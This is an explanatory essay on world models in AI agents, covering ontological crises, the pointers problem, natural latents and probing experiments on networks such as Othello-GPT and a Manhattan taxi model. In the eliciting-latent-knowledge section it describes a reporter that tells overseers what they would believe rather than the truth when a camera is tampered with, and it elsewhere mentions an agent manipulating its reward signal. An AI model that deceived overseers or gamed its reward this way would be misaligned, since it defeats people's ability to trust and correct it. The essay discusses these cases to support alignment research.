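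Trained networks arguably manage without these answers already. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a transformer trained on records of agents predicting one another would never get stuck in an infinite regress, because it would have learned what such agents tend to do instead of simulating them. A network also doesn't need an exact copy of the world. For example, one trained to predict flips of a fair coin would soon assign heads a probability near 0.5.

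Demski and Garrabrant answer this sort of objection by saying that they study ideal agents to understand reasoning, not to run them, and that an embedded agent faces some problems different in kind from AIXI's. They are right about part of the list, but approximation deals well with the problem of size and with infinite regress. It also gives a network usable guesses about things it can't compute, though it doesn't guarantee their quality.

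But approximation doesn't help when the agent's own behaviour makes its training data out of date. Suppose a hundred delivery robots share a network that has learned, correctly, that the back door is usually quiet. If they all go there, it won't be quiet any more. More data from before the robots arrived would only make the network more confident that the door is quiet. To predict the crowd, each robot would have to account for the others running the same program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats it as an open problem whether ordinary training can produce networks that reliably anticipate such changes.

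## Whether an agent's concepts match ours

An agent smaller than its world has to leave most of that world out of its model, and it may not keep the same things a person would. Even models that make identical predictions can use different variables, like the two models of the door, one with a lock and one with a guard. So Levine asks whose variables a world model will be in if an observer recovers it from an agent's choices. This matters most for goals, because a goal stated in one model's variables may have no clear meaning in another's.

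### The diamond maker

Suppose an engineer wants an agent to make as much diamond as possible. The agent's model describes the world as atoms, so the engineer defines diamond as carbon atoms with bonds to four other carbon atoms. Later the agent learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no variable for "carbon atom". The engineer could repair the goal by counting nuclei with six protons. But the old goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen, should count as much as ordinary carbon, because the old model couldn't express the distinction. If the agent then adopts a model based on quantum fields, the goal has to be translated again, and by then the engineer may not understand the model well enough to do it.

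If an agent's goal is defined in terms of its model of the world, the goal may become undefined when the agent replaces that model. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent can avoid it by having a goal about its own inputs, whose definition stays the same when its model of physics changes. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal that it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

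De Blanc's alternative is to carry the utility function across to the new model. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, the matrix *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> holds the old model's transition probabilities, and *A*<sub>0</sub> holds its probability of each observation in each state. *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> and *A*<sub>1</sub> do the same for the new model. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map ψ goes the other way. The method looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

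$$\sum_x\left[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\right]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where *D* adds up the KL divergences over all states. The first term is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The second term covers the opposite direction, and the last two require the models to predict similar observations. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

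De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The map splits the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would want.

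The result is less clearly right for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand at the third location from the left, the same map would send that location to the fourth from the left in the new model. In the old corridor, the third location was also second from the right, and the map happens to preserve that description instead. Neither model determines which description the programmer meant. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and it also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change.

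### Values that depend on hidden variables

People's own goals raise the same problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about hidden variables in people's world models. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy cares about the stranger's actual happiness, not about seeing a smile or believing that the stranger is happy. But "happiness" is a variable in that person's model and may not correspond to anything in a more accurate one. For example, someone who believes in ghosts might sincerely want them to be happy, but a more accurate model would contain no ghosts.

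An AI trying to help a person can therefore run into problems whichever model it uses. If it uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly, but its own model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, those variables refer to.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible futures and learns from their rankings. If the pictures don't show that a future includes a genocide, people will rank it as highly as the same future without one. The AI could then learn to prefer hidden genocides to visible ones. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their models of the world at all. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker considering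 genetic engineering.

Observing an agent's behaviour also can't settle whether its concepts match ours. For example, we can't infer from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a concrete training problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

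To predict the footage from a tampered camera, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside it. The engineers add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

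Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, and the translator would use this to determine whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. People believe the truth in every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers there. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

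This worst-case argument shows that the training data can't exclude the human simulator, but it doesn't show that training would usually produce one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether the simulator or the translator would result, and they then looked for ways to favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since only the translator gives different answers when a real diamond and a fake produce the same footage. But a reporter could also get that reward by varying its answers at random. Adding more cameras would help in practice, though Christiano and colleagues think it's dangerous to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

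### When a translation must exist

The direct translator assumes that human concepts are functions of the predictor's variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when that has to be true. Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities to two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each uses a hidden variable, Λ<sub>*A*</sub> or Λ<sub>*B*</sub>, to explain the connection between the parts. Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. That means it meets two conditions:

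- **Mediation:** the two parts are independent given the variable, so *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | λ) = *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | λ) *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable, so *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) = *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0. Here *H*(Λ | *X*) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Anyone can measure it accurately from any reasonably large region, and once they know it, the detailed motion of molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting the motion in a distant one.

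The idea behind the proof is that Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so it must contain any information they share. Alice can work out her variable from either part, so it is shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use all of *X*<sub>1</sub> or all of *X*<sub>2</sub> as his variable, since the parts are trivially independent given either one. Alice's variable is therefore certain to be a function of his only if it meets the redundancy condition, which requires that she can recover it from each part.

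Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Somebody flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Bob's variable is the exact bias, and the two batches are independent given that bias. Alice's variable is whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

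With errors of this kind, the theorem guarantees that

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where ε<sub>med</sub> is the error in Bob's mediation and ε<sub>red</sub> the error in Alice's redundancy. Bob's error is zero, so his variable determines hers to within about 0.12 bits.

The translation doesn't work in the other direction, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time are both "mostly heads" to Alice. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and her variable accounts for only 0.9 of them, so it fails mediation badly. If she instead recorded which of ten equal ranges the share of heads falls in (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), her variable would account for about 2.9 bits, but her redundancy error would rise to about 0.4 bits because more coins would be close to a boundary. Longer batches reduce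 this conflict between the two conditions. With 100,000 flips in each batch, the redundancy error for "mostly heads" falls to about 0.006 bits.

The division into parts also matters. If each part were a single flip, neither would reveal much about the bias, and the errors add up as the number of parts grows. Alice and Bob have to agree on a suitable division before they can use the theorem. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent.

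Even a small average error can be serious if it falls in the cases that matter. An average uncertainty of 0.12 bits could mean that Bob's variable determines Alice's exactly in 88% of cases and gives no information about it in the other 12%. If "the diamond is in the vault" translated with the same average uncertainty, that 12% could include every case of tampering. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the vault anyway, because it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and the predictor forecasts the footage much better than people do.

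A perfect translation can also match variables that refer to different things. Given two long series of sensor readings, "the door is locked" is very nearly a natural latent in one model, and "the guard is holding the door" is very nearly one in the other. Each variable determines the other, as the theorem requires, but the two models predict different results from using a screwdriver on the door.

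### Concepts as well-organised notebooks

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts come at many levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers several levels at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label matches any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible.

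Suppose the answers about fluids take 40 pages, those about animal populations take 30, and both also need 20 pages on differential equations. The clerk then has to carry this many pages:

| Arrangement | Question about fluids | Question about populations | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| One notebook for each subject | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| A separate notebook for the shared equations | 60 | 50 | 90 |

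The third arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor and is the only one that treats differential equations as a concept. In the mathematical version, hidden variables replace the notebooks, and information replaces their length. For a series of coin flips, the most general variable is the coin's bias, and the most specific ones describe individual flips.

A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions takes no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations for the same questions approximately correspond to each other. So two agents that organise their knowledge this well can translate between their concepts.

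This is encouraging, but some sets of questions have no condensation that is even close to perfect. *Condensation* also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the assumption about fetching every matching notebook is hard to justify except by its results. Above all, the agents have to start with the same questions. Eisenstat doubts that there is one correct way to represent the world, although the theorem gives conditions under which a given set of questions has one.

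### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. A typical test uses images with captions. For each image, researchers find the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the image's caption, and count how many of these captions belong to the ten images. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap rises with the models' ability.

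Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones give researchers more layers to search for the best match. The study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, and corrected for these effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall geometry, the correction reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are similar, but not on how far apart those things are.

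That conclusion is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers. With fixed layers, CKA still trended upward, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question. They also partly explain why *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap in nearest neighbours collapsed on much larger sets of images. With more images, the ten nearest neighbours are much more alike, so the test depends on agreement about finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

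Researchers also disagree about what causes the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 after training. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the networks' shared design, though random networks may also look alike because they preserve much of the structure of their inputs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that three reliably grouped related concepts, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This suggests that the models had learned more about which words occur together than about what they mean.

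The evidence supports some convergence between networks, at least on which things are similar, but this agreement doesn't ensure that one network's concepts translate into another's. Two networks could agree about the neighbours of almost every image while one of them represents a real diamond and a fake identically, in which case no function of that network's variables could recover the difference. Networks can also share a concept while disagreeing about similarity. If one represents colour most strongly and another represents shape, they will disagree about which doors are similar, yet both may accurately record whether a door is locked. To show that a concept translates, researchers have to test the particular concept they care about, including in unusual cases.

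These tests also examine how models represent images and text, not how they predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to models conditioned on actions as largely unexplored.

### Concepts that depend on the agent

A sceptic would expect an agent's useful concepts to depend on its goals, senses and resources. One version of the door robot, whose key was always far away, needed to remember only whether both of its sensor readings had been "locked". That distinction was ideal for the robot's task and memory, but it isn't a natural way to classify doors. An animal that navigates by smell could divide a street into regions that have no names in any human language. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, in a related criticism of the platonic hypothesis, that similarity between networks may be a spurious correlation,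 and that we can't tell what a network represents without looking at how it uses the representation in a task.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect an agent's concepts to match ours. A system that can pass only limited information between parts of its model should tend to use natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that explain the connection between those parts. A system that can't rely on any single observation should also favour them, because it can recover them from several places. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must have a short list of likely meanings before they hear a word.

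Babies, however, have the same kind of body, brain and needs as the adults who teach them. Today's networks learn largely from text that people wrote and pictures that people chose to take, which may be enough to explain any concepts they share with us. An agent that learned mainly from its own experiments would be a much better test.

An agent may also share some of our concepts but not others. Temperature leaves evidence throughout a gas, and almost any agent that has to predict the gas's behavior will find the concept useful. There may be little evidence outside a smiling person of whether they are really happy, and an agent can predict a great deal without knowing. Many of the things people value most are closer to happiness than to temperature in this respect.

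## Experiments on world models inside trained networks

Every agent in the experiment by Richens and colleagues had a world model built in. Other researchers train networks without a built-in model, in worlds small enough that every state is known exactly, and then look for a model that formed during training. Some read and alter the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Others examine only the outputs and check whether they all fit one consistent world.

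### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory of past games can't explain this, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

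To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. They fed it partial games and recorded the 512 activations at one layer, together with the true state of each square (black, white or empty). They trained a probe on 80% of these records and tested it on the rest. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

$$p=\text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where *x* is the list of activations and training adjusts the weights *W*. Each possible state of the square gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong about only 1.7%.

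A low error rate doesn't establish that the network computed the board state, because the activations also carry information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from those. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a network with random weights, and these probes were wrong about 26% of squares. Most of the computation must have happened in the trained network rather than in the probes.

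Even so, the network might not use the information the probe detects. Someone could estimate how long a robot has been running from its motor temperature, even if nothing in the robot uses that temperature to tell the time. To test for use, Li and colleagues chose a square mid-game and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for that square. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones missed), compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Because no training game contained those boards, the network can't have memorised the legal moves for them.

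Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear code for whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so its code for a disc that stays black still changes on every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for linear probes for colour. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations was enough to change the predicted moves, with an average of 0.10 errors.

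Othello-GPT updates its internal representation of the board after every move, so an observer can add a hypothetical move to the input sequence and read the resulting board from the network's activations. This amounts to querying a transition function, so the network has an implicit world model in the full sense, one that predicts what actions do as well as representing the current state. There is no evidence that it uses this model to look ahead, and its training task, predicting legal moves, did not reward doing so.

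The network also seems to find legal moves without using its internal board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a few shortcuts may be enough to find them. Altering the internal board still changed the network's moves as they expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so they suspect that several mechanisms operate at once.

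In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. However, Yuan and Søgaard trained these models on Othello moves, so the result doesn't show what language models learn from ordinary text.

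### Beliefs about hidden states

Othello has no hidden information, but *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examines sources of symbols whose state the network can't see. One example repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the next digit is the random one. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but because the observer doesn't know whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. The digit after next is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A network trained to predict one digit at a time must therefore distinguish these histories, even though they lead to the same prediction for the next digit.

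For a source with three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on such a source, which they chose because correct Bayesian updating produces a fractal pattern of points. They then looked for the linear map that best turned the network's 64 activations into the correct beliefs. The mapped activations showed the fractal, even when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre.

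A second source produces two random digits and then a third that records whether they differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept more information than it needed to predict the next digit, as one would expect from Nayebi's theorem about memory. In this case, Shai and colleagues could recover the beliefs only by combining the activations from every layer.

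These sources had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so whether the network uses the beliefs is unknown. Nothing the network did affected the source, so the experiment couldn't test whether the network could predict the results of actions. For something as complicated as a board game or human language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network has activations. The network would have to compress it, and Shai and colleagues leave open what would be lost.

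### A plan inside a model-free agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so planning ahead helps. Some states therefore can't be reached from others, so the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't apply. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined an agent that learned the game from 250 million moves, with no explicit world model. Its network has a block of memory for each square of the board and does three rounds of computation before each move.

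Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict two things from each block: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either prediction could be "never". The probes had only 160 weights each and did far better than similar probes given only the visible board. Combined across the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

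To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's code for "never" to squares on the short route, and the code for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, and the percentage when they added random codes of similar size instead.

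| Change to the agent's plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same change with random codes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same change with random codes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

So the agent stores intentions and acts on them. It is harder to establish whether it forms them by planning. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes they decoded became more accurate, as one would expect if it was still searching. The agent began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the same stage of training as the probes began to work well. In some levels, the decoded plan begins with a tempting but blocked route and then switches to one that works. These are individual examples, so they are weaker evidence than the success rates in the table.

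An agent that rejects a blocked route must have some information about what pushing a box would do. But Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan, not a transition function, so the evidence for a world model is indirect. They also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan, and a fully visible 8 × 8 puzzle with no randomness is a favourable setting for finding planning.

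### Do the outputs fit one world?

A network can nearly always make legal moves without modelling anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that contains no information about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

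Their tests look further ahead. In a world with a finite number of states and no randomness, any two sequences of moves that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. Two sequences that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though it may take many moves for the difference to appear. Let *L*(*q*) be the set of legal continuations from state *q*, and let *L<sub>m</sub>*(*s*) be the set that the network accepts after sequence *s*, meaning that it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. A network that has fully recovered the world satisfies

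$$L_m(s)=L(q)\quad\text{for every sequence } s \text{ that leads to } q.$$

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. It generates 30 continuations from the network after one sequence and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Its recall score is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second.

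The test results for Othello agree with the evidence from probes. The network trained on random games, whose internal representation of the board Li and colleagues altered, scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction. A network trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games are poor evidence of what the rules allow.

Vafa and colleagues also gave simple seating puzzles to language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often judged a new statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after another set with the same meaning. The highest compression score was 0.53, for a version of Qwen 1.5. These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

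### A street map of Manhattan

In the best-known experiment in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next direction in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. Almost all the predicted turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid.

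Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, using real streets wherever they could. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

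The problem showed up when the networks had to take detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the shortest-route network completed only 66% of its routes. When the chance was 10%, it completed 6%. The random-walk network did much better, completing 51% of its routes even when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

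In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas published a rebuttal, *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection next to the taxi's destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would be right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in 8% of trials when they used the codes of random intersections.

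Beckmann and colleagues also recovered the streets, which are the transition function of this world. Given the network's state at an intersection and a legal turn, linear probes identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for intersections left out of the probes' training. A separate part of the network's internal representation encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

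The implied map was so strange because the network's codes for 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of its activations. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the code for a different intersection can become the strongest. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Most of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes, but a few put the taxi on streets that don't exist, which Vafa and colleagues' reconstruction then added to the map.

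If this explanation is right, giving the network its correct position should improve its performance. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position code after every turn, the share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed, so losing track of position may not be the only problem.

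The compression test is also strict because small errors add up. If each continuation has 40 turns and the network has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each turn, it would pass on all 30 continuations only about 30% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still identified the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. A low score can therefore mean that the network performs poorly on long rides, rather than that it fails to represent the current intersection.

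But the rebuttal doesn't apply to the other two networks. The table combines the 2024 compression and distinction (recall) scores with the 2026 results.

| Training routes | Compression (2024) | Distinction (2024) | Intersections reliably decoded (2026) | Next intersection identified (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
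| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Both approaches find a poor map in networks trained on efficient routes. Those routes use a small fraction of the possible turns, so a network can predict them well without learning the rest of the city. Most records of human behaviour resemble the efficient routes more than the random walks.

Changing the training task can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network also trained to predict its own next internal state had a compression score of 0.71, the highest of the methods compared. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training networks to predict several steps ahead made their internal states more similar when different routes led to the same place.

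*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that in general no method can learn exactly which sequences are legal from examples alone, so perfect scores may be an unrealistic standard. It proposes a weaker one, soundness, which requires only that the network's next move is legal after every legal sequence. Soundness is possible in theory, and a single illegal move disproves it, so it makes sense to search for sequences that cause illegal moves instead of testing typical ones.

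### Planets without gravity

The taxi tests examine a network doing the job it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test what it does with a new one. They train it a little further on a small set of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and watch how it generalises. The new answers depend only on the true state of the world. For instance, each Othello board might be randomly assigned a 0 or a 1. A network that has learned to think in terms of boards should then give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board. If *m<sub>D</sub>*(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x* after fine-tuning on examples *D*, and φ(*x*) is the true state, the two basic scores are

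$$\Pr\left[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\right]\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Pr\left[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right],$$

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether the network treats equal states alike, and the second whether it tells different states apart.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same design with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play legal moves had not raised either score. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

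The study's main example is planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers, and got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One involved the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

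*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the network's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, which started out random. The initial codes therefore didn't reflect which bins were close together, and the network learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

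Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100, a linear probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results reversed, and the probe recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δ*t* Newton's law gives approximately

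$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where *r* is the planet's position and *a* its acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has to calculate something like *a*. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and its predictions were more accurate.

This reply is only partly convincing. Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't alter any activations, so they haven't shown that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Their task was also easier, since every planet orbited an identical sun, while Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. But the reply does show that failing to find Newton's law isn't the same as having no model, since an ellipse is a good model of an undisturbed planet's orbit.

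For an agent, the difference appears when something disturbs the orbit. If a rocket pushes an asteroid, the old ellipse no longer applies, but Newton's law still gives the new path. None of these networks was trained on examples of a push, so training did not favor the model that would handle one. This is the gap Pearl describes between association and intervention.

### When the two approaches disagree

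Suppose a delivery robot has an accurate floor plan of most of a building and a memorised list of turns for the rest. Researchers could find the plan with a probe, and changing the robot's position on it would change where the robot went. If they tested its routes, they would also find turns that fit no possible building, and both results would be correct. Othello-GPT seems to be a similar mixture, with an internal board that it uses throughout the game and shortcuts that appear towards the end.

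The random-walk taxi network gives inconsistent outputs for a different reason: its map is good, but its estimate of its position is sometimes wrong. No test of its routes could have revealed this, because an error in the map and an error in position can produce the same wrong turn. Beckmann and colleagues could also have found the map without learning how often the network would go wrong, which anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know as well.

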